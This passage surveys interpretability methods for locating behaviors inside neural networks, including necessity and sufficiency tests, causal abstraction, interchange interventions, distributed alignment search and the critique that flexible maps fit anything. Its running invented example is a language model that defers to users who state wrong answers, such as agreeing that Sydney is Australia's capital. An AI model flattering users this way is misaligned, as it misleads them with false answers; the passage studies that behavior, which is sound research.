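*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the cause as a network's input falling inside a certain region, which avoids choosing a single value for "on" or "off". The method samples many inputs from inside and outside the region. Its version of PNS is the share of inside samples that produce the target output multiplied by the share of outside samples that do not. Wrongly placed regions could score highly with only one sample on each side,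 but larger samples showed that they were misplaced.

This approach makes "off" precise but no longer describes individual cases. Multiplying the two shares treats a prompt's response to one intervention as independent of its response to the other. In the worked example, the product is 0.906 × 0.67 = 0.607, but the actual share of compliers is 0.576 (576 of the 1,000 prompts).

### Text that the model samples at random

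The case for exact answers is weaker when a model's output is partly random. The software that runs a language model usually samples each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model refuses a request, then complies when a researcher ablates a component and runs it again. The ablation may have caused the change, or the second run may have sampled different tokens by chance.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, remove this ambiguity by keeping the randomness fixed. Their method relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of drawing from a list of options with given probabilities. For each possible token, the software adds a random number from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the model's score. It then picks the token with the highest total:

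next token = the token with the largest (score + noise)

This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, but all the randomness is now in the noise, so fixing the noise determines the text. To find how an existing text would have read after an intervention, Ravfogel and colleagues first draw noise values under which the original model would have produced that text. They then run the altered model with the same noise.

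The probabilities do not determine how the noise works. Suppose that ablating a component lowers the chance of refusal from 70% to 50%, and that the model has only two possible responses. With Gumbel noise, the choice is equivalent to drawing a single random number between 0 and 1, with the model refusing if the number is below its chance of refusal. Ablation then stops a refusal only if the number lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so PN is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If the model instead makes an independent draw after ablation, half of the original refusals disappear and PN is 0.50. Both accounts fit every rate that an experimenter could measure.

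Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. They defend theirs because it is simple and because psychologists have modeled human choices in a similar way since the 1920s. The convention is reasonable, but the resulting PN is not a discovery about the network. Joshi and colleagues are right that interventions alone do not determine the counterfactual.

A researcher can often avoid the problem by having the model always choose its most probable token, which makes the whole run deterministic, or by measuring, before sampling any tokens, how much ablation changes the probability of refusing. Both methods restore exact comparisons, but the first describes a model that never samples, and the second replaces a yes-or-no behavior with a matter of degree.

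### A component that serves many behaviors

A component can score perfectly on both tests and still not be a sensible location for a behavior. Copying the complete output of a model's last layer from a run in which the model refuses makes any other run end in refusal, and copying it from a run in which the model complies removes the refusal, so PN and PS are both 1. They are also 1 for deferring to the user, writing in French and everything else the model does, because all of it passes through the last layer. Looking for a smaller component helps, but a small component can also serve many behaviors. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components for a behavior.

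The last layer lacks specificity, the degree to which intervening on a component changes the behavior in question without changing others. Ravfogel and colleagues found failures of specificity when they compared texts from GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B with their counterfactual versions. Interventions aimed at one property, such as gender, also altered unrelated completions.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) show how easily an experimenter can mistake a general-purpose part for a specialized one. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that ran early home computers and the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare each method's findings with how the chip actually works.

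In one experiment, they used a simulation of the chip to disable its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the rest, roughly a tenth of the total, stopped one or two of the games.

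If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the transistor is necessary for that game and apparently for nothing else. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that this is a Donkey Kong transistor, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as those needed to add numbers. One game may fail without a particular operation while two others happen to run without it, and the pattern would probably not hold for a fourth game.

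Supporters of the stricter view can reply that the experiment tested only necessity. Switching on one transistor in an adding circuit would almost certainly not make the chip run Donkey Kong, so the transistor would fail a test of sufficiency. This is a fair defense of requiring both properties, but the example of the last layer shows that it is incomplete.

The experiment also shows a weakness in measurements of specificity, which is that they depend on which behaviors a researcher compares. When only three games are compared, part of an adding circuit can look specific to one of them. Similarly, ablating a component might stop refusals and leave answers to trivia questions unchanged even though the component also handles politeness, legal topics and the second person. The comparison should include behaviors that plausibly share machinery with the one under study. As a complement, Jonas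 and Kording suggest making the system repeat a single operation, so that a failure can be traced to that operation rather than to a whole game.

### Switches and dials

Philosophers of biology also use "specificity" to mean how finely a cause can be used to control its effect. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, traces the idea through several definitions, including one by James Woodward. Woodward compares a radio's on/off switch, which determines whether any station plays, with its tuning dial, which determines which one. The dial is the more specific cause because it has many positions and most of them bring in a different station.

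Ferreira Ruiz also describes a way to measure this property, which Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed. It is the amount by which setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect:

specificity = H(effect) − H(effect, once someone has set the cause)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a dial has eight equally likely positions, each with its own station, setting it removes 3 bits of uncertainty. An on/off switch with two equally likely positions removes at most 1 bit.

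A similar distinction is between instructive causes, which determine the particular features of an effect, and permissive causes, which only make the effect possible. *Permissive and instructive causality* compares an instructive cause to a billiard ball, whose speed and angle determine how the next ball moves, and a permissive cause to an open door, which does not determine who walks through. In a cell, the enzyme that builds RNA is closer to a permissive cause, because changing it slows or stops production, while changing the DNA sequence changes which RNA the cell makes.

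The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) cannot distinguish a component that turns a behavior on or off from one that adjusts it by degrees, because they allow the component only two states. A component that merely permits a model to answer, without determining what it answers, could have a PN of 1 for refusal, deference or any other response. Neuroscientists have proposed that a brain area is merely permissive if the animal recovers after permanently losing it, but Slonina and colleagues caution that other circuits could also take over from an area that was originally instructive.

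Networks allow a more direct test if the behavior has more than two forms. Suppose a model defers to users who misstate the capital of Australia, agreeing with one who says Sydney and another who says Melbourne. A component that only permits deference has the same value in both runs, so swapping its value between them changes nothing. If the component instead carries the answer the model is about to accept, moving its value from the Sydney run into the Melbourne run should make the model agree that the capital is Sydney.

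## The view that the component must match a variable in a causal model

If a component taken from the Sydney run makes the model tell the Melbourne user "Sydney", the component carries an answer but may play no part in the decision to defer. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to specify the component's supposed role, then work out what each swap should produce if the component plays that role. On the causal abstraction view, a component is the location of a behavior only if the swaps produce the results predicted for a variable in an explicit causal model.

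Atticus Geiger and several groups of co-authors developed this view. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues set out a three-stage method. A researcher writes down a causal model that might explain the behavior, searches for components that might correspond to its variables, and tests the correspondence with interchange interventions. They tried the method on two networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences, using sentences with many words like "every" and "no". The network based on BERT got 88% of a hard test set right, and its internals partly matched a tree-shaped causal model of the logic. The other network, which had an older design, got 46% right and showed no such structure.

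### What has to match

An alignment pairs the high-level causal model with the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it in two parts:

- an assignment of each high-level variable to its own group of the network's variables, where groups cannot overlap and anything outside them is ignored
- a rule that translates the activations in each group into a value of the high-level variable.

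The rule usually maps many different activations to one value, and this loss of detail can make an explanation better. If someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson. It would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so the useful variable is whether the target was red.

The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether a researcher intervenes first and translates afterwards, or the other way round. For every intervention *i* that the alignment can translate:

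translation of (the network's state after *i*) = the high-level model's state after (the translation of *i*)

The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs. For a hidden component, researchers construct it from ordinary runs by taking the activations on each input to represent the high-level variable's value on that input. If two inputs give the component the same activations but give the variable different values, the alignment fails even before any intervention. Activations that no input produces have no translation, so in this kind of analysis researchers can interpret only interventions that use values from real runs. This is why they rely on interchange interventions rather than steering.

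Large trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output) / (swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. Only pairs of different inputs provide further information. The number of pairs is the square of the number of inputs, so researchers usually test a random sample of them.

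### One swap, step by step

The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes. The output is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if only one pair matches. An obvious causal model for the task has two intermediate variables:

*Y*1 = whether the first two shapes are the same

*Y*2 = whether the last two shapes are the same

output = whether *Y*1 and *Y*2 agree

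Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this model. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons. The alignment pairs the first four with *Y*1 and the last four with *Y*2, and ignores the hidden neurons in later layers.

Let the base input be pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is false. Let the source input be square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the output is again false. If a researcher sets *Y*2 in the base to its value in the source, both variables are true, so the high-level model gives true. The network also gives true when the researcher overwrites the last four neurons in the base run with their values from the source run, although it gives false on each input by itself.

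With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for each variable. Overwriting both groups of neurons from two different sources adds 531,441 combinations. The network gives the same output as the high-level model on all of them, so the match is exact.

### What the test adds to accuracy

A network can give the right output on every input and still fail the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show this with a network that computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. It has two hidden neurons:

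neuron 1 = 0.45 × (input 1) + 0.05 × (input 2)

neuron 2 = 0.05 × (input 1) + 0.50 × (input 2)

True counts as 1 and false as 0, and the network outputs true if the two neurons add up to more than 1.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
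| False, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

All four outputs are correct. The hypothesis is that neuron 1 stores the first input and neuron 2 stores the second. To test it, we run the network on the base input (false, true) and replace neuron 1's value with its value on the source input (true, true). If the hypothesis is right, the network now has true for both inputs and should output true. But the sum is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, which is not above the threshold, so it outputs false.

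There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each neuron, or 32 swaps in all. The network fails 6 of them, for an IIA of 26/32 = 81.25%. It fails because each neuron's value also includes a small contribution from the other input, and the sum exceeds 1 only when both contributions are present. In normal operation, both are always present when both inputs are true, so testing outputs alone would not reveal the dependence.

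The score overstates how well the network matches the high-level model. The high-level model outputs true for only 8 of the 32 swaps, and the network gets just 2 of those right. A network that output false after every swap would score 75%. Geiger and colleagues write that the higher the IIA, the more a researcher is entitled to reason about the causal model in place of the network. This is reasonable for comparing IIAs, but a single IIA means little unless we know what a useless component would score.

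A low score is also evidence against a particular alignment, but not necessarily against the causal model. The two neurons together determine both inputs exactly, so the network would pass every test if the researcher swapped the right combinations of the neurons instead of one neuron at a time. Geiger and colleagues instead changed the network by training it on a failed swap, and a single step raised its IIA to 100%.

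### Deference as a variable

The following invented example applies the same test to deference. A researcher proposes that a language model uses three variables when a user states an opinion along with a question:

- *E*, the answer that the facts support
- *O*, the user's opinion
- *D*, whether to defer, which might depend on how insistent the user sounds.

The proposed rule is that the answer is *O* if *D* is on and *E* otherwise.

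In one run, a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model defers and answers "Sydney". In another, a user suggests in passing that the capital of Canada is Toronto, and the model answers "Ottawa". If a component carries *D*, copying its value from the first run into the second should turn deference on and change nothing else. The model should then answer "Toronto", the second user's suggestion, which neither original run produces.

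The table shows what the model would answer after a swap in each direction, depending on what the component carries.

| What the component carries | Canadian question, value from the Australian run | Australian question, value from the Canadian run |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, whether to defer | Toronto | Canberra |
| The answer the model is about to give | Sydney | Ottawa |
| *O*, the user's opinion | Ottawa | Toronto |
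| *E*, what the facts support | Canberra | Sydney |
| Nothing relevant | Ottawa | Sydney |

Each row has a different pair of answers, so these two swaps can distinguish the five cases, at least for a component that carries only one of these things.

A component that carries only the finished answer fails here, but it could pass if the prompts were poorly chosen. Suppose both users had asked about Canada and both had said "Toronto", one of them insistently. Copying the finished answer "Toronto" from the run with the insistent user into the other run would make the model agree with the second user, just as switching deference on would. The swap therefore tests for *D* only if the two users hold different opinions.

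The choice of prompts also determines what a useless component would score. Suppose the model defers on half of prompts and the user is wrong on half, with no connection between the two. Swapping a component that does nothing never changes the answer. The high-level model predicts a change only when the two runs differ in *D* and the user in the base is wrong, which happens in a quarter of pairs. The useless component therefore has an IIA of 75%. A researcher can detect it by reporting separate scores for swaps that should change the answer, where it gets 0%, and swaps that should not, where it gets 100%.

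### Mediation and ablation as weaker tests

Many researchers test components without writing down a model like this one. Geiger and colleagues show that two of the most common methods are special cases of causal abstraction in which the high-level model has only three variables.

Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a component. Suppose a researcher changes the input from *x* to *x*′ and measures the output as a number, such as the score of the token "Sydney". There are three effects:

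total effect = (output on *x*′) − (output on *x*)

direct effect = (output on *x*′ with the component held at its value on *x*) − (output on *x*)

indirect effect = (output on *x* with the component set to its value on *x*′) − (output on *x*)

The indirect effect is what an interchange intervention measures, with *x* as the base and *x*′ as the source. If the score is 2 on *x*, 10 on *x*′ and 7 after the swap, the total effect is 8 and the indirect effect is 5. If the indirect effect always equals the total effect, the component is a complete mediator. Geiger and colleagues prove that this is the same as saying that the network matches a chain:

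input → component → output

The chain has no direct arrow from the input to the output, so the input affects the output only through the component. But the chain doesn't specify what the component's values mean, because its middle variable is the component's activations under another name.

A component that carried *D* and nothing else would not be a complete mediator. Moving it from the Australian run into the Canadian run would give "Toronto", whereas moving a complete mediator would give "Sydney". A researcher searching for complete mediators of deference would therefore pass over the component that carries the decision and choose one that carries the finished answer.

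Ablation corresponds to a different arrangement, which statisticians call a collider because two arrows meet at one variable:

input → output ← whether the component is ablated

The variable on the right is a switch that the experimenter operates. The network behaves normally when the switch is off, and the behavior under study disappears or gets worse when it is on. The high-level model has no variable for the concept that the component is supposed to represent. According to Geiger and colleagues, ablation can establish whether a network uses a concept but not how.

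Suppose ablating a component stops all deference. The component might carry *D*, but it could just as well carry *O*, since a model that no longer represents the user's opinion cannot adopt it. The collider is consistent with both cases, but the swaps in the table distinguish them.

The same collider describes circuit analysis, in which researchers ablate everything outside a chosen set of connections and check whether the behavior survives. It also describes causal scrubbing, in which they replace activations with ones from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and check whether performance is maintained. Causal scrubbing uses a high-level model only to choose the replacement inputs. Researchers never intervene on that model, so they don't compare its response to an intervention with the network's.

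### Why a whole layer always passes the weaker test

A chain by itself cannot localize a behavior. The entire state of any layer, at every position in the text, passes as a complete mediator with an IIA of 100%, just as the last layer passes tests of necessity and sufficiency for every behavior. Later layers receive only a layer's full state, so copying that state from the source into the base always gives the source's output, even in a network with random weights.

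The whole layer does not qualify under the causal model with *E*, *O* and *D*. Copying the layer's state from the Australian run into the Canadian run gives "Sydney", but the causal model's output is "Toronto". The layer carries the question, the facts and the other user's opinion as well as the decision to defer, so the swap moves all of them.

This protection depends on the prompts as well as the variables. If every pair of prompts shares the same question and the same opinion, the whole layer passes even the richer test, because the source's answer and the predicted answer always match. To reject components that carry too much information, the researcher has to choose pairs that differ in information the component is not supposed to carry.

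### Learning the alignment

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows which component to test. Early studies searched for it by trying many sets of neurons, which is slow and misses any variable that the network stores along a direction in activation space rather than in a particular set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns these directions by gradient descent.

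The method needs a way to swap a direction and leave the rest of a layer alone. Let *h* be the layer's vector of activations and *v* a direction of length 1. The swap is:

new *h* = *h*(base) + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*(base)) × *v*

This moves the base to the source's position along *v* and changes nothing orthogonal to *v*. To swap a multidimensional subspace, the researcher adds one such term for each of several mutually orthogonal directions.

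Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an AND network that stores its inputs like the toy network described at the start, but with the 20-degree rotation reversed. It outputs true if its neurons add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Giving the base the source's first input should make the output true. Swapping neuron 1 leaves the output false, because the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Swapping along the direction that stores the first input changes both neurons, to 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network outputs true.

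To find such directions in a trained network, DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations. The researcher chooses the layer and reserves a certain number of the rotated dimensions for each high-level variable. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a base and one or more sources.
2. Perform the swap in the high-level model and record its output as the target.
3. Perform the swap in the network, using the current rotation.
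4. Adjust the rotation so that the network gives the target a higher probability.

The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = sum over all swaps of −log(probability that the network gives the target output after the swap)

The network's weights never change. DAS learns only where to cut the layer's activations into parts.

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality and compared three causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table shows the IIA that DAS reached in a version with 16 neurons per layer. Guessing would give about 50%.

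| Variables in the causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Which shape comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The results support one explanation over another that predicts the same answers, and they link it to one layer. A search through sets of neurons reached only 60% for the best model, so researchers who used only that method would probably have concluded that the variables were absent. The 90% for the first pair alone probably reflects an imperfect search, since directions that work for both pairs should also work for one. All these figures come from the swaps that DAS trained on, and each is the best of three attempts, so they may be somewhat too high.

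A second experiment gives a reason to be cautious about even a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100%. But within that subspace, the researchers found a smaller one that matched the identity of the first word with an IIA of 97 to 98%, so the original subspace stored the two words rather than whether one implies the other. The same check on the hierarchical equality network found no trace of individual shapes, so that network did store the comparison.

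A component that seems to carry *D* could likewise hold only the information behind the decision, such as how insistent the user sounds and what expertise the user claims. It would pass every swap, because later layers could compute from these whether to defer. A high IIA shows that the component supplies what the rest of the network needs to determine *D*, but not that the model has computed *D* by that point.

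Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could in very large ones. The result in very large networks is early evidence for the objection that a flexible enough alignment can fit anything.

### Which variables researchers have found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding variables in language models. One of its tasks uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" In the proposed causal model, the language model first works out the position of the correct choice and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct choice is fourth in the base, where the letters are A to D, and second in the source, where they are Q to T. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the output B, while copying the letter should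 make it R.

The benchmark also includes science questions in the same format, questions about cities, and two-digit addition. For cities, the variables are continent, country and language. Swapping the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not answers about the country or language. For addition, the variable is the 1 that people carry from the ones column to the tens column. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32.

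The table gives the IIA at the best layer for two small open models from 2024, with Gemma 2 2B before the slash and Llama 3.1 8B after it. "Selected neurons" means the method learned which individual dimensions of the vector to swap. "Full vector" means the researchers swapped all of them.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, color questions | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
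| Position, color questions | 96 / 93 | 76 / 66 | 69 / 69 |
| Letter, science questions | 94 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Position, science questions | 88 / 84 | 80 / 82 | 74 / 72 |
| Continent | 84 / 77 | 65 / 69 | 64 / 61 |
| Country | 67 / 61 | 64 / 61 | 57 / 53 |
| Language | 70 / 66 | 57 / 59 | 56 / 58 |
| Carried 1 | 37 / 66 | 45 / 64 | 36 / 46 |

The full vector does perfectly on the letter, which is the finished answer, and much worse on most variables that come earlier in the reasoning. The argument about whole layers predicts this pattern, but it doesn't apply exactly, because the full vector here is the residual stream at one position, and the other positions keep their values from the base input. Swapping everything at one position can therefore succeed if that position holds little else that matters at that depth. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a still smaller model, the full vector reached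 95% for the position of the correct choice.

DAS leads most clearly on the position variable in the color questions, and Mueller and colleagues judge it the best method overall. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. The evidence that language models use these variables is strong for multiple-choice questions but weaker for cities, where the score for country was 67%, not far above the 57% for the full vector.

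No method convincingly found the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. The models may not add by carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace can isolate, in which case DAS would miss it. A low IIA is consistent with either explanation.

Mueller and colleagues discard every pair of prompts in which the model answers either one incorrectly. This filter makes sense for studying how models solve problems, but it would remove most of the cases of interest in a study of deference, because a model that defers to a mistaken user gives a wrong answer.

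DAS is also slow because it must learn a new rotation for every layer and every subspace size a researcher tries. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search first. It swaps each variable in the causal model and each candidate component in the network, and records how each swap changes the output. It then pairs variables with the components whose effects are most similar, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections while minimizing the total difference between paired items. A researcher can intervene on the matched components directly or use them to decide where to run DAS.

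On hierarchical equality, direct matching reached an average IIA of 99.3% in about 4 seconds, while DAS reached 99.7% in about 184 seconds. Chang and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add four-digit binary numbers. They did find the carries in this network, and DAS reached 99.1% whether it searched every step or only the steps picked out by matching. This makes it less likely that the failure on language models comes from a general difficulty with carries, although a tiny network trained only to add is a much easier case.

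On multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 2B, the full DAS search averaged 89.6% accuracy and took about 510 minutes, while DAS guided by the matching averaged 87.5% and took about 25 minutes. In the one run for which Chang and colleagues list the chosen layers, both searches selected layer 17 for the position of the correct choice. For the answer letter, the full search selected layer 20 and the guided search selected layer 24. Yet their accuracy for the letter across runs was almost identical, at 87.0% and 86.9%. The layer a search selects is therefore not necessarily the only one where the variable can be found, as expected given that the residual stream passes information from layer to layer.

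Direct matching also loosens the definition of a swap. Chang and colleagues multiply the change in each component by an adjustable strength, and choose the strength that gives the highest IIA on a separate set of prompts. The intervention can therefore stop short of the source's value or go past it, and going past it is closer to steering than to an interchange. They note that a high IIA supports a match only on the pairs tested and does not establish an exact abstraction. Their method requires a researcher to specify how to intervene on the network, but not which activations stand for which value of the variable.

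## The view that a match proves little without further assumptions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activations before swapping part of them, which makes sense if networks store variables along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, as long as they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any invertible map, they can match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would then be no evidence about where a behavior is, because a suitable map would exist for almost any layer.

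### Why an unrestricted map always fits

An interchange with a general map *f* has three steps. The experimenter uses *f* to convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, replaces some of these with the corresponding numbers from the source run, and converts the result back into activations for the later layers to use:

new *h* = *f*⁻¹(the list *f*(*h*(base)), with some entries taken from *f*(*h*(source)))

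If *f* is a rotation, this is DAS. The theorem allows *f* to be any function that pairs each setting of the layer's activations with exactly one list of numbers. It relies mainly on two conditions:

- Input-injectivity: no two inputs give a layer the same activations, so every layer retains enough information to tell which input the network received.
- Output-surjectivity: at every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations from which the later layers would produce it, whether or not any input leads to that setting.

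Three conditions remain. The inputs must be listable one by one, as all possible texts are. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order with room to spare, and it must answer every ordinary input correctly. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy input-injectivity if their activations are exact real numbers. Output-surjectivity can fail because a language model's vocabulary may contain tokens that no final vector can make the most probable, but this seems to be rare.

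The deference example shows why the proof works. Let the Australian prompt be input 1 and the Canadian prompt input 2. Since each input produces different activations, *f* can convert them into a list whose entries are all that input's number. With two entries, the Australian run becomes (1, 1) and the Canadian run becomes (2, 2). The researcher pairs the first entry with *D*, the decision whether to defer, and reads *D* from it by looking up the value the high-level model gives *D* on the input with that number.

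Moving *D* from the Australian run into the Canadian run gives the list (1, 2). No input produces this list, so the researcher can still choose which activations it represents. The high-level model predicts "Toronto", and output-surjectivity guarantees that some setting of the activations makes the network answer "Toronto". The researcher defines *f* so that (1, 2) converts back to one of those settings, and does the same for every other mixture. There are always enough settings, because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many possible real-valued activations. Every swap then has the predicted effect, so IIA is 100%.

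The construction uses no facts about how the network handles deference. The map applies the rule about when to defer, so the network only has to keep track of its input and turn a suitable internal state into a word. The same construction would work equally well for any other causal model that gives the same answers on ordinary prompts, however absurd its intermediate variables. Interchange interventions restrict the test to values from real runs, but that doesn't rule out the construction, because the 1 and the 2 both come from real runs.

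### Perfect scores on untrained models

The map in the proof is a lookup table too large to write down for a real model. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether gradient descent can find powerful maps in practice. Their non-linear maps were reversible networks, which are small neural networks that can also run backwards. Adding layers makes the map more complex.

The first experiments used hierarchical equality. When the map was a rotation, IIA was again much lower in the last of the three layers than in the earlier ones. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence that the comparison was located in the early layers. Even when the network being studied had random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five attempts, compared with about 50% for guessing.

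In the second task, indirect object identification, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, "Juana". The proposed causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If an experimenter sets this variable to "first" in the example, the answer should change to "Kristi".

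Sutter and colleagues tested this causal model on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in models of every size when their weights were still random. A network that fails the task can score this well because the theorem requires correct ordinary answers only for swaps that leave the activations unchanged, such as when the base and source are the same input. In other swaps, the map can supply the right answer.

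The 410-million-parameter model began to perform the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached it only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore seems to reduce how complex a map must be to achieve high IIA.

Gradient descent also did not find every match that the theorem guarantees. A third causal model for hierarchical equality, which only copies the first shape before computing the answer, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks were too small, since the activations did seem to contain the first shape. The experiments thus show that some false matches are easy to find, but not that all of them are.

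### Many explanations of one small network

Even with very simple maps, several explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", among other ways. Their network was small enough to search exhaustively.

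Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and tried to pair their intermediate steps with sets of neurons. They found 159 pairings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, deleting parts of the network and keeping whatever still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85 different circuits. On average, they could label each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with the activations.

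The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect pairings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

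Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. This is too strict for a claim about location. If one layer computes a value and passes it to the next, both layers carry it, and a researcher who finds it in either is right. The finding that two different algorithms fit perfectly is harder to explain away, because they give different accounts of what the network computes to reach its answer.

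*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment is not unique even for one network and one causal model. It is unknown how much freedom there is in choosing an alignment for a large language model. Such a model has far more components than these toy networks, which could allow more alignments, but it also has to use them for many tasks, which could rule some out. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale to show why.

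### Naming the rivals that remain

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues apply this standard to claims about models' internals. They ask researchers to name the quantity they claim to know, the interventions they used, and the rival hypotheses that those interventions cannot distinguish.

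Suppose a researcher swaps a subspace between prompts about capital cities, using a certain class of maps, and obtains a high IIA for *D*. The researcher concludes that this subspace carries the decision to defer, but the result leaves other possibilities open. The subspace might represent only how insistent the user sounds. Another subspace might carry the decision equally well. The model might also handle medical questions differently.

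The prompts limit which rival explanations a researcher can rule out. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no analysis of those texts can separate the two. If every insistent user in an experiment is also rude, the researcher cannot tell from the swaps whether insistence or rudeness makes the model defer. More swaps of the same kind would not help, but it would help to add a few prompts in which the user is insistent and polite.

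Joshi and colleagues make a similar demand of the pragmatic view. They argue that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in the situation that matters. They accept that how much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. For instance, steering may require finding only the right subspace, while editing a single fact may require identifying the individual elements within it.

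*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves which ambiguities are harmless when each high-level variable has its own block of numbers. Applying any reversible function to the numbers within a block preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks, as does moving the numbers to new positions if the researcher keeps track of which ones belong together. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

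Suppose one number is 1 if the model will defer and 0 if not, and a second number is 1 if the user is wrong and 0 if not. Someone then replaces the first number with one that is 1 when the original two differ and 0 when they are equal. No information is lost, since the original first number can be worked out from the new pair. But to switch deference off, an experimenter must now copy the second number into the first. Neither value of the new first number means "do not defer" on its own, so the first number is no longer the location of the deference variable.

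Two researchers who find the same subspace but draw different axes inside it agree about where the variable is, but neither can justify calling one of those axes "the deference direction" without further evidence. But Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks correspond to the variables, so their theorem cannot be used to choose among the 159 pairings in the XOR network.

### Two audits of published claims

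Joshi and colleagues' audit of 186 claims gives indirect evidence of how often researchers state the assumptions their claims depend on. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that can imply more than the method supports. Most of these were one level too strong on Pearl's scale of association, intervention and counterfactual, and 12.4% of all scored claims were two levels too strong. In a typical case, researchers run a patching experiment and then describe "the circuit" for a task, as though it were the only one.

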